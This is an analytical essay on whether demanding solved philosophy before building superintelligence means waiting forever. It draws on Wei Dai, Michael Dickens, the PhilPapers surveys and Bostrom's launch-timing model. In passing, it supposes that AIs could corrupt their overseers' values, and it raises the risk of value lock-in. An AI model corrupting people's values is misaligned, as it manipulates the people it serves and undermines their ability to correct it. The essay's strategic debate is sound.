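# Does requiring solved philosophy before advanced AI mean waiting forever?

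## What is the demand to solve philosophy first, and what is the objection to it?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Some people who worry about it think humanity should first answer certain philosophical questions, fully or at least well enough, such as what is valuable, which beings matter morally, and how a rational agent ought to reason and choose. This demand is the solved-philosophy requirement. Critics reply with the indefinite-delay objection, which is that philosophers have argued over such questions for more than two thousand years and still disagree. Waiting for them to finish, the critics say, would postpone advanced AI forever, and meanwhile people would go on dying of illnesses that it might have cured.

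### Why anyone makes the demand

People make philosophical mistakes all the time and often recover from them. Slave-owning societies had confident theories about whose interests counted, and later generations rejected them. A superintelligence might prevent this kind of correction. If one AI, or a few, hold most of the power in the world and act on a fixed set of values, any mistake in those values will persist. This is usually called lock-in, an outcome that fixes values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot correct them. A bad enough lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe, because that term covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, including extinction. Everyone could survive, and even be fairly content, and the future could still be a small fraction of what it might have been.

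Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, has pressed this worry for more than a decade. Dai's 2013 post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* lists what an AI would have to know to run the universe well, which Dai remarked is more or less all of philosophy. The AI would need moral philosophy to tell which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, and moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it might be stuck with bad decisions "for eternity".

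For example, an AI might run trillions of simulated minds for some useful purpose, having been taught by its builders that software cannot feel. If they were wrong, it would be causing suffering on an enormous scale, and nobody would be in a position to object. Dai gives copying as an example of a problem we can already foresee. An agent with a thousand exact copies knows that they will all choose as it does, and it has to decide whether to treat its own choice as settling theirs. Humans almost never face this question, but a program that runs on many machines could face it every day.

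Dai measured the stakes by astronomical waste, the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused. In the post, the term also covers any other very large shortfall from the best outcome, including resources put to bad use. One reader objected that the notion comes from total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being, and that someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering would reject it. Dai answered that such a person still needs an AI that prevents astronomical suffering, and would have to solve the same problems to specify one. That seems right, but it doesn't answer people with smaller ambitions. Another reader would have been happy with an AI that improved life on Earth and left the rest of the universe for later. Somebody then asked what would stop people from creating private hells in simulation, and others suggested that the AI could prevent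 this by restraining only people on Earth. An AI with that job would require much less philosophy, though still enough to determine what to forbid.

### Which routes need the answers in advance

The 2013 post distinguishes three ways of coping with open philosophical problems. In "Normative AI", the builders solve the problems themselves and code the solutions into the AI. "Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI" uses the minds of human philosophers as a component, without the builders understanding what doing philosophy consists of. In "White-Box Metaphilosophical AI", the builders use metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed, to understand that reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm.

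Dai saw problems with all of these approaches. Normative AI would require the builders to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might face "from now until the end of the universe". A black-box AI is hard to test or debug. In some designs it must also become superhumanly powerful before it can run the simulated philosophers, so it might do damage before it had their answers. Dai thought the white-box approach looked the most promising, mostly because so few people had tried it.

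Dai then recommended making people smarter first, for instance through embryo selection, rather than waiting for existing philosophy departments, reasoning that humans are good at ordinary science and can survive mistakes in it. The post was partly an argument with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was planning at the time to build a safe superintelligence directly.

By 2019, the list had grown to five ways AI could go right (Dai, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*).

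| Route | What has to be in place first | When the answers come |
|---|---|---|
| Program in the solutions | Solutions to all the important philosophical problems | Before launch |
| Program in metaphilosophy | An understanding of philosophical reasoning as good as our understanding of mathematical reasoning | After launch, from the AI |
| Have the AI learn philosophy from humans, or simulate them | A reliable way to learn from people or to simulate them | After launch |
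| Stop technological progress after AI but before space colonization, and think | Worldwide coordination | During the pause, perhaps with AI help |
| Build AIs that accept correction from their users | Enough users who care about philosophy, and protection for them and their values | Eventually, if ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime |

The pause in the fourth row is the long reflection, a proposed period after the main existential risks are under control, in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Dai mentions thousands or millions of years. Only programming in the solutions requires the answers beforehand. Programming in metaphilosophy requires a method beforehand, and the remaining routes require neither, though they need other things that may be just as hard to get.

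The 2019 argument concludes that every known route looks likely to go wrong somewhere, given competition between developers, the difficulty of coordinating, and the ways human judgment fails under unusual power or persuasion. A commenter called Shmi dismissed this as an argument from lack of imagination, since nobody had shown that the list of routes was complete. Dai agreed that it might not be, but replied that when people work on a problem for some time and find only difficult approaches, this is evidence that the problem is difficult. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about correctable AI and thought it might "just work", though he was very uncertain. One can accept everything Dai said in 2019 and conclude only that more people should work on philosophy. To conclude that advanced AI must wait, one must also believe that the routes that don't solve philosophy first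 are too dangerous to try.

### Three strengths of the demand

"Solve philosophy first" can mean at least three things, and the objection has a different force against each.

The complete version requires a correct answer to every philosophical question that bears on what a superintelligence might do. No one in this debate holds it. Dai described it in order to set it aside, because nobody can list the questions, let alone answer them.

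The good-enough version covers only the questions that bear on irreversible choices, and requires only answers reliable enough to avoid a terrible or badly impoverished future. William_S, a commenter on the 2019 post, suggested to Dai that it might be impossible to answer everything well enough for an optimal future, but not so hard to answer enough for a pretty good one. Dai granted "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but thought it unwise to rely on luck when the aim is to reduce existential risk. Shmi's example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, illustrates a good-enough answer in physics. The theory yields some of the most precise predictions in science, though on Shmi's account its mathematics is still inconsistent.

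Michael Dickens, who advocates a pause in AI development, holds something close to the good-enough version. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, starts from the assumption that researchers manage to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals it is supposed to pursue. "Post-alignment problems" are the other existential problems that AI may bring: misuse, the welfare of animals and of AIs themselves, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent people in power, moral error. Dickens considers four responses:

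- studying which approach to these problems is best;
- pausing frontier AI until we know how to solve them, and alignment too;
- building human-level AI as an assistant, and holding off superintelligence until "we're on stable ground philosophically";
- steering a superintelligence toward solving them itself.

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (July 2026), Dickens argued for pausing as soon as possible instead of waiting for the human-level assistant. Dickens prefers the pause without much confidence, and doubts both that it is achievable and that it would help, but doubts the alternatives more.

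The 2025 post argues against relying on research because comparable philosophical problems have seen "depressingly little progress in 300 years", so another ten will not settle them. The same reasoning casts doubt on a pause, since it is unclear why twenty or fifty years would achieve enough if three centuries achieved so little. Dickens partly concedes this, writing that a pause might not raise the chance of solving these problems, since most people don't care about topics such as wild animal welfare. The indefinite-delay objection is strongest here, because a pause whose end depends on knowing how to solve such problems has no set end date, and Dickens expects progress to be slow.

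But much of Dickens's list, including unemployment and coups, calls for laws and institutions more than for philosophy. One commenter on the 2026 follow-up, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, went further, arguing that once someone can align an AI with a person's considered values, all that remains is a struggle over whose values go in, like a very high-stakes election. Dickens answered that power-hungry people win these struggles, which is a reason not to build such an AI. That argument for a pause doesn't depend on solving philosophy first.

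Dickens also writes in the follow-up that if a superintelligence has locked-in values, then we must solve the problems of moral philosophy in advance. That sounds like the complete version of the demand, but a footnote softens it. Dickens's best bet for that case is something like "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal for an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and acts on that. Its builders would supply a procedure and leave the conclusions open.

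This is close to the trusted-method version, which requires a trustworthy way of answering philosophical questions and leaves the answers for later. Dai's white-box approach fits this version, as does Dai's suggestion in the 2019 discussion that researchers solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 podcast interview with Dai, lists as its first topic whether we need metaphilosophy before we can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future.

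This version requires less than the good-enough one in one respect, because nobody has to know before launch whether insects, for example, matter morally. But it may not be any quicker. Dai pointed out in 2019 that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so a critic who thinks philosophy is never finished can make the same objection about metaphilosophy.

### The objection, premise by premise

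Written out in steps, the indefinite-delay objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody can meet the standard that the solved-philosophy requirement sets.
2. The requirement forbids building superintelligence until somebody meets that standard.
3. So the requirement forbids building superintelligence forever.
4. Never building superintelligence would cost too much.
5. So we should reject the requirement.

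The argument is valid, so anyone defending the demand has to deny premise 1, 2 or 4. Premise 1 is very plausible if "the standard" means complete answers, but then the argument refutes a position nobody holds. To count against Dai's or Dickens's position, premise 1 has to be true of good-enough answers or of a trusted method, which is much less obvious. The next section tests the premise by examining whether philosophical questions can ever have good enough answers.

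An objector could also replace the "nobody can" of premise 1 with the weaker claim that meeting the standard takes longer than the wait is worth. In the 2019 discussion, Dai thought it fairly likely that we will need at least a hundred years, and saw little strategic difference between that and thousands. A century is a finite wait, but almost everyone now alive would be dead by the end of it. The weaker claim is easier to defend and weakens the demand nearly as much. The section on how long waiting is worthwhile when philosophy moves slowly covers this claim.

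Premise 2 depends on what kind of rule the requirement is, and the same later section is relevant to that question. It also depends on whether the philosophy has to come first at all, which is the subject of the section on doing the philosophy after advanced AI arrives. Step 3 has support apart from premises 1 and 2, because the institutions that enforced the wait might refuse to end it even if somebody meets the standard. A separate section covers whether a temporary wait could become permanent in this way.

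Premise 4 gets three sections because delay does several kinds of harm. The first is what the people and animals alive now would lose, and the second is astronomical waste. The third comes from background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than the AI whose launch is under consideration. During each year of waiting, a pandemic or a nuclear war could happen without a superintelligence to help.

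### Two rules for waiting

Under a threshold rule, you wait until a fixed standard is reached, however long that takes. For example, a driver might refuse to use a car until it passes its safety inspection, even if the garage needs three weeks to get a part. Under a marginal rule, you wait only as long as another year of waiting would do more good than harm. A cook following this kind of rule keeps the stew on the stove while ten more minutes would improve it enough to justify keeping hungry guests waiting, then serves it even if it could still be better.

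Premise 2 assumes a threshold rule. Someone who wants more philosophy before superintelligence but follows a marginal rule will at some point decide that enough has been done, so the objection as written doesn't apply to them.

The difference came up in an exchange between Dai and the philosopher William MacAskill, under MacAskill's 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Dai wrote that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, humanity probably could not solve some of the risks from AI or reduce them "to an acceptable level". Dai's examples were AI welfare, which may depend on understanding consciousness; the concentration of power; and defenses against AI persuasion, which may depend on metaphilosophy. MacAskill, who also favors slowing down, asked why anyone would frame the goal that way instead of asking how much good each bit of delay does. MacAskill estimated that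 the value of a slowdown grows at most logarithmically with its length. With logarithmic growth, each doubling adds the same value, so stretching the period of explosive AI progress from six months to a year gains as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Dai replied that the later years may be worth more than this suggests, because several problems all have to be solved. Dai illustrated this by comparing the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the number of years of pause and f is the chance of having solved one problem, that chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If there are four such problems, independent of one another, and the future goes well only if all four are solved, the chance of solving them all is about 6% with no pause,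 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first.

This answers the claim that short pauses capture most of the value, but it doesn't justify a threshold rule. In Dai's example, an extra year is worth most at the ten-year mark and less after that. With sixteen problems instead of four, the peak moves only to thirty years. Dai gave two other reasons why later years might be worth more. A pause gives people with enhanced intelligence time to grow up and join the work, and humanity may at some point become wise enough to choose a good AI policy. Dai's standard wasn't rigid, either. Dai imagined a wiser humanity choosing to pause until the risk is acceptable, "or something like this but perhaps more complex involving various tradeoffs", and allowing tradeoffs is a step toward a marginal rule.

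### Whose losses count

Premise 4 and any marginal rule need a way to add up gains and losses. Two views about whom to count give very different totals.

On a person-affecting view, we should judge choices by how they affect people who exist now or will exist anyway. A couple with this view who are deciding whether to have a third child would consider the effects on themselves and their two children, but wouldn't count the happy life the third child might lead as a reason to have it. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice also count, so a couple with this view would include the third child's happiness among their reasons.

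On a person-affecting view, a century of delay is bad mainly because of the deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented, and the vast populations that a well-founded future could hold add little or nothing to the case for waiting. On an impersonal view, those populations outweigh nearly everything else. Each year of delay is then a large loss in absolute terms because resources go unused, but a permanent mistake about value would be a far larger loss.

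## Can philosophical questions ever be answered well enough to end the wait?

People who think philosophy will never be finished usually point to how little philosophers agree. David Bourget and David Chalmers measured the extent of agreement in their profession with surveys in 2009 and 2020. Their questions covered ethics, the mind and decision theory, all of which are on Dai's list of what a superintelligence would need.

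### How much philosophers agree

Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers they targeted at 99 leading departments replied in 2009. Each of the thirty questions offered two to four answers, and respondents could also give another reply, such as that the question was too unclear to answer. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from more countries, expanded the list to 100 questions and received 1,785 completed surveys. Some people answered both times, so we can see whether their views changed after eleven more years of argument.

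The table below covers four of the questions. In metaethics, moral realists think some acts are right or wrong whatever anybody believes about them, and anti-realists deny it. In normative ethics, deontologists judge acts by duties and rules, consequentialists by results, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. Physicalists think the mind is entirely physical. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box with a thousand dollars in it. The closed box contains a million dollars only if a very reliable predictor has already predicted that you will take it alone. As in Dai's example of the thousand copies, the answer depends on whether to treat your choice as settling something that it doesn't cause.

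| Question | Answer | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 56% | 60% | 55% | 56% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% | 31% | 28% |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 26% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| | Consequentialism | 24% | 21% | 29% | 24% |
| | Virtue ethics | 18% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 57% | 57% | 61% | 59% |
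| | Non-physicalism | 27% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 31% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| | Take one box | 21% | 20% | 23% | 22% |

The 2020 PhilPapers survey made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which lowered many of the single-answer figures. PhilPapers corrects for this with a measure called swing, which compares the change in one answer with the average change across all the answers to that question. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the largest swing was 5.9 points, toward refusing to divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five. Most swings were below two points. These respondents were also more evenly divided among the three moral theories in 2020 than in 2009.

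A superintelligence would make some of the questions added to the survey in 2020 urgent. Of the respondents, 39% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% rejected it, while 35% accepted that flies are conscious and 38% rejected it. Asked about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, 54% thought the person would die and 28% thought the person would survive.

The surveys may exaggerate the disagreement. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that their answer options often overlapped or left out possibilities, so two people who chose different answers may not have disagreed by much. About 80% of the 2020 respondents described their approach as analytic, the dominant style in English-speaking departments, so the figures provide little evidence about other traditions.

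### What the past implies about the future

Philosophers could disagree this much and still be making steady progress. To find out whether they are, Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, measures progress as collective convergence to the truth on the big questions that philosophers would have listed at the start of a period. Using today's list would make any field look stuck, because a question tends to stay on it only while people disagree about the answer.

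Chalmers argues that, by this measure, philosophers have made much less progress than mathematicians and natural scientists. David Hilbert posed 23 open mathematical problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

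Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always include a premise that opponents can reject without much difficulty. Philosophers who dislike a conclusion can usually work backward, find a premise to deny, and end up with a more sophisticated version of their old view. Rejecting a well-replicated measurement in physics is much harder to defend. Newer methods mostly have the same problem. For example, drawing a conclusion about consciousness from a brain scan requires a premise connecting the two, and that premise is often as controversial as the conclusion.

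*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how professional philosophers have produced more and more work over the long term without converging on the big questions. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to shorten the wait by hiring more philosophers.

One reply is that philosophers do solve problems, but we then stop calling them philosophy. Physics, psychology and linguistics all began as parts of philosophy. This is a reason for hope for someone waiting to launch a superintelligence, since an answer from a neuroscience lab is as good as one from a philosophy department. But Chalmers points out that the new sciences have often left the original question open. For example, psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body.

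The philosopher Eric Dietrich is more pessimistic than Chalmers and holds that philosophy has not progressed at all. He imagines Aristotle attending a modern university. The physics lectures would baffle Aristotle, but he would feel at home in the philosophy class, and the professor might even agree with him. I don't think this example is very strong, because a course in modern logic would baffle Aristotle too, and no ethics professor today would sympathize with his defense of slavery. At most, the example shows that philosophers are still interested in the same topics.

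Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think humans may not be intelligent enough to answer the big philosophical questions, just as dogs are not intelligent enough to do algebra. Van Inwagen argues that we are probably below the required level, because our poor record makes it unlikely that we are far above it, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were only just at it. Chalmers replies that humans do seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so the coincidence may not be so strange, but he leaves the matter open. If McGinn and van Inwagen are right, premise 1 is true of current humans, though perhaps not of the enhanced humans Dai hoped for.

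Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many problems in the past and that we should expect them to solve reasonably many in the future. One of his examples is Descartes's argument that thought cannot be physical, because we clearly understand that matter is just extension in space and that thinking is nothing like it. The argument failed when scientists and philosophers later gave up the idea that matter is just extension. His other example is Hume's argument that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed ones have been, since the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Nearly all philosophers now accept that evidence can make a conclusion reasonable without logically guaranteeing it. In both cases, people solved the problem by giving up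 an assumed limit on what could be true or what we could reasonably believe.

Stoljar accepts that solved problems often have successors. Philosophers still argue about consciousness and matter, but he thinks they are asking a different question from the one Descartes asked. He also thinks that answers in every field raise new questions. A reply to Stoljar, *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, objects that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

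If Stoljar is right about the history, his examples count against the claim that philosophers never solve anything, but they give us little reason to expect an answer to any particular question by any particular date. Someone deciding whether to run a trillion simulated minds needs to know whether those minds can suffer. Learning that Descartes had the wrong definition of matter doesn't help much with that decision, which depends on the answer to the successor question.

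### Recognizing a right answer

Suppose that somebody does answer one of these questions correctly. Everyone else still has to find out that the answer is correct.

In an online discussion with Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the real answers to hard philosophical problems should fit on a page once the confusion is gone. Dai replied that short answers can be hard to establish. His example was P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. The answer is yes or no, but it is of little use without a proof that others can check. Dai said we don't know what would play the role of the proof in philosophy. In his view, the best we can do is gain confidence very slowly, as people keep trying and failing to find holes in an idea or come up with a better one.

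To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think a new theory of consciousness is as likely to be right as wrong, and that if it is wrong, each decade of criticism has a 20% chance of exposing the mistake. If the theory survives fifty years of criticism, you should be about 75% confident in it. That rises to about 90% after a hundred years and 99% after roughly two hundred. The wait is just as long if the theory was right from the start, because a right theory looks the same as a wrong one that nobody has refuted yet.

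The calculation also assumes that critics can find the mistake. If they all share a blind spot, the theory could survive forever. Dai pointed out that the people who first proposed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory (roughly, the view that you should choose whatever has the best expected result given your probabilities) missed problems that others found later.

If we relied on agreement among experts instead, it wouldn't be obvious which experts to ask. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion who picked a side on the existence of God were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may convince people, or believers may be more likely to choose the field, and we can't tell which from the survey. Experts' judgments can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read two cases. Among respondents who would not push a man off a footbridge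 to stop a trolley from killing five people, 33% of those who read that case first also refused to divert the trolley in the simpler case, compared with about 16% of those who read it second.

Even famous refutations don't convince every philosopher. If you read the correct time off a stopped clock, you have a justified true belief, but most people would say that you don't know the time. Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind to argue that knowledge is more than justified true belief, and Chalmers cites this as something philosophers have largely agreed on. Yet 24% of the philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question on the subject accepted or leaned toward the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Philosophers are also quite inaccurate at estimating how widely their colleagues hold particular views, according to *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013).

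Chalmers thinks a good argument can give one person knowledge even while their peers reject it. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to allow an AI launch would have to pick this person out from everyone else who feels equally sure. Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, but Dai read the solution and was not at all satisfied. Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, describes an acquaintance who is pretty sure their unpublished idea would make AIs philosophically competent. Either Yudkowsky or the acquaintance might be right, but there is no agreed way to check.

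### Is "well enough" any easier?

We may not need this much certainty to get a "pretty good" future, as William_S suggested to Dai in 2019. William_S had in mind something like human-descended beings living happy lives, even if they miss out on much larger possibilities. Dai thought one such possibility was influencing universes bigger or richer than our own. Dai conceded that this might be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case we would lose nothing by never understanding it, but didn't want to rely on getting lucky. William_S accepted the argument as a good reason to put more effort into philosophy, but didn't accept that a pretty good future requires a great deal of progress.

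Dai then raised a problem for the modest goal too. AIs might corrupt people's values, either by accident or because someone uses them to do it, and Dai saw few ways to prevent this without a lot more philosophical progress. Rohin Shah was less worried about accidental corruption. Shah thought that if the people overseeing an AI know about the danger and are cautious, an AI that accepts correction would take care not to corrupt their values. Dai answered that people can want to be cautious without knowing how.

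That is also a problem for "well enough" as a standard. Physicists can tell that quantum electrodynamics, Shmi's example, is good enough despite its mathematical flaws because they can compare its predictions with measurements, but nobody can measure how far a theory of value is from the truth.

We also need a view about value to judge which futures are pretty good. In one possible future, ten billion people live long and happy lives on Earth, computer programs do all the work, and the rest of the galaxy stays empty forever. On a person-affecting view, this could be an excellent outcome. On an impersonal view that adds up everyone's well-being, it achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value and is arguably an existential catastrophe. If the programs can suffer, it could be terrible on either view.

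But people who disagree about moral theory often agree about cases. No theory of normative ethics had more than 37% support in the 2020 survey, even counting people who endorsed more than one. Yet 75% of respondents thought capital punishment was impermissible, and 77% would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Deontologists, consequentialists and virtue ethicists can all reject a future full of torture without deciding which theory is right. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post similarly argued that ordinary decent values would avoid most of the worst outcomes, and that much of the danger comes from trying to maximize the good instead of settling for "good enough".

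This suggests a rule we could apply without resolving the theoretical disputes: a plan is good enough if its irreversible effects aren't terrible on any view with serious support. Somebody would have to decide which views have serious support, but that is easier than deciding which one is true. On some questions, though, every permanent choice is terrible on at least one of these views. If we create trillions of AI workers and they turn out to be conscious, we may have created trillions of slaves. If we ban conscious AIs forever, then on some impersonal views we lose most of the value the future could have had. The only plans that pass are the ones that leave the question open. So the rule helps us avoid lock-in, but we can't use it to determine when we have done enough philosophy to make a permanent choice.

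We could also settle the matter by procedure. Juries convict when they have no reasonable doubt, although lawyers still argue about what "reasonable doubt" means. In the same way, an international panel could vote on whether the answers are good enough. This would let the wait end, and it may be the best we can do. But unlike a conviction, the panel's decision couldn't be appealed after a lock-in.

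### What is left of premise 1

Against the complete version of the demand, premise 1 is true, since nobody can even list all the questions.

The objection is much weaker if the answers only have to be good enough. We may already have good enough answers to some questions, such as whether extinction or torture on an enormous scale would be terrible. For others, such as which programs are conscious, nobody has shown that a good enough answer is beyond us, though it may be if McGinn and van Inwagen are right about human intelligence. The objector can instead argue that we couldn't tell when we had met the standard, which I think is a fairly strong claim. If advocates of waiting require only that the answers be reliable, we might meet that requirement without knowing it. If they also require people to know that the answers are reliable, someone could reasonably dispute any proposed end to the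 wait.

The trusted-method version is the hardest to judge because hardly anyone has worked on it. Dai reported in 2023 that he had made little progress alone and had found almost nobody else interested. The same commenter who favored "good enough" doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy. Another replied that, if there isn't, choosing which approaches we endorse before handing the questions to smarter AIs becomes more urgent. Philosophers don't currently agree on methods. In 2020, 50% of survey respondents counted philosophy based on intuitions among the most useful methods, and 29% rejected it.

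We can test a philosophical method on old questions that are now settled, but we can't check a single new answer about consciousness that way. Using only what people knew in 1700, a good method should lead us to conclude that slavery is wrong. Applied to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, it should produce a counterexample like the person who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock. There are few settled cases to use, and a method that passed could still fail on questions about digital minds. But these tests would provide some evidence about the method long before anyone had settled those questions. Until more people have tried to develop such a method, it is too early to say that nobody can.

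## What does delay cost the people and animals alive now?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, and many of them die of diseases that become more common with age. A superintelligence might cure those diseases and reverse aging. If so, everyone who died while waiting for philosophy to be solved would have missed these treatments. These deaths are a large part of the case for premise 4, the claim that never building superintelligence would be too great a loss.

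With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths. If we count only people now alive and weigh them equally, these figures imply that a year's delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the extinction risk from superintelligence by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The delay would probably lose fewer lives than this assumes, since even a superintelligence would need time to get treatments to everybody.

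### Risky surgery

Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction. In the 2026 paper he takes a person-affecting view, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth about ethics. He leaves the impersonal view for another occasion and sets aside several topics he calls "arcane", including digital minds that matter morally.

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some writers have, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette can expect to be fine. In reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

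He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient will probably live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but if it works, it adds many years of better health. Accepting a large risk can make sense in this situation, but so can waiting a while if a more skillful surgeon is on the way.

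### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. If that risk stayed constant, a person could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400.

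Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 years in expectation, and not launching gives 40. So launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because aging proved very hard to treat, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit on x would fall to one third. Bostrom also considers that life after the launch could be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, each year after the launch would count double, and the limits would rise.

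| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk if life is as good as now | If it is twice as good | If it is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

It doesn't matter much whether 1,400 is the right number. With 400 years the limit would still be 90%.

These limits apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom has a formula for the best launch date when waiting makes a launch safer.

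### How much the limit depends on our attitudes to time and risk

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, even their own, and Bostrom values each year 3% less than the year before in most of his later calculations. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about as much as 18 years at full value, and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. Even within a person-affecting view, then, whether launching is worth a 50% risk depends on how much we discount the future and how good we expect life after the launch to be.

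Most people also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom thinks few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this by making each additional year worth a little less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. In his middle setting, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as valuable. Without discounting, that lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

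This is a small change for something that seems so important, and the setting may allow too much risk. Someone who followed it and had 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 more years, but would accept one between death and 105 more years. Many people would surely refuse that too. Economists can estimate how people trade a few years of life against better health, but nobody has ever had to choose between an ordinary lifespan and a gamble on living a thousand years.

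### Priority for the worst off

People's interests differ a great deal, but the model treats everyone as an average person with 40 years left. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year has only a 35% chance of surviving a ten-year delay, even if that risk never rises, while a healthy 20-year-old has a better than 99% chance. People who are poor, in pain or miserable also have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well.

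Many ethicists hold a view called prioritarianism, which says that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch of advanced AI, because it gives extra weight to the people whom delay would hurt most. He finds that the poor have fewer years left on average than the rich, even though poor countries have younger populations.

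Old people may not be badly off in the relevant sense, though, since an 85-year-old has arguably already had more than their share of life. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of the same genetic disease, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug, so the number of years someone has already lived can't be what matters. The total length of their life is a more plausible measure.

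A rival view is that a life is complete at about seventy, so dying before then is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. Bostrom concedes that this would make the best launch date significantly later, because the young could lose a normal lifespan if the launch failed, while the old would gain little if it succeeded. He suspects that the view is attractive mainly because old age now involves so much illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people that ill still want to live, healthy ninety-year-olds presumably would too.

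The prioritarian argument also depends on the cure reaching the people it is meant to help. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, decades after doctors learned to cure it. Several readers raised similar doubts when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One asked why the calculation always gives everyone a longer life. If only a tenth of humanity got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 176 years, and the limit in the go/no-go model would be 77%. If only one person in a hundred got them, the limit would be about 25%.

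Another reader, cousin_it, objected that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. In cousin_it's view, a more likely failure is that a few powerful people get an AI that obeys them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Someone replied that servitude makes no economic sense once machines do every job better. Cousin_it answered that the powerful want to feel socially dominant, even if it makes no economic sense.

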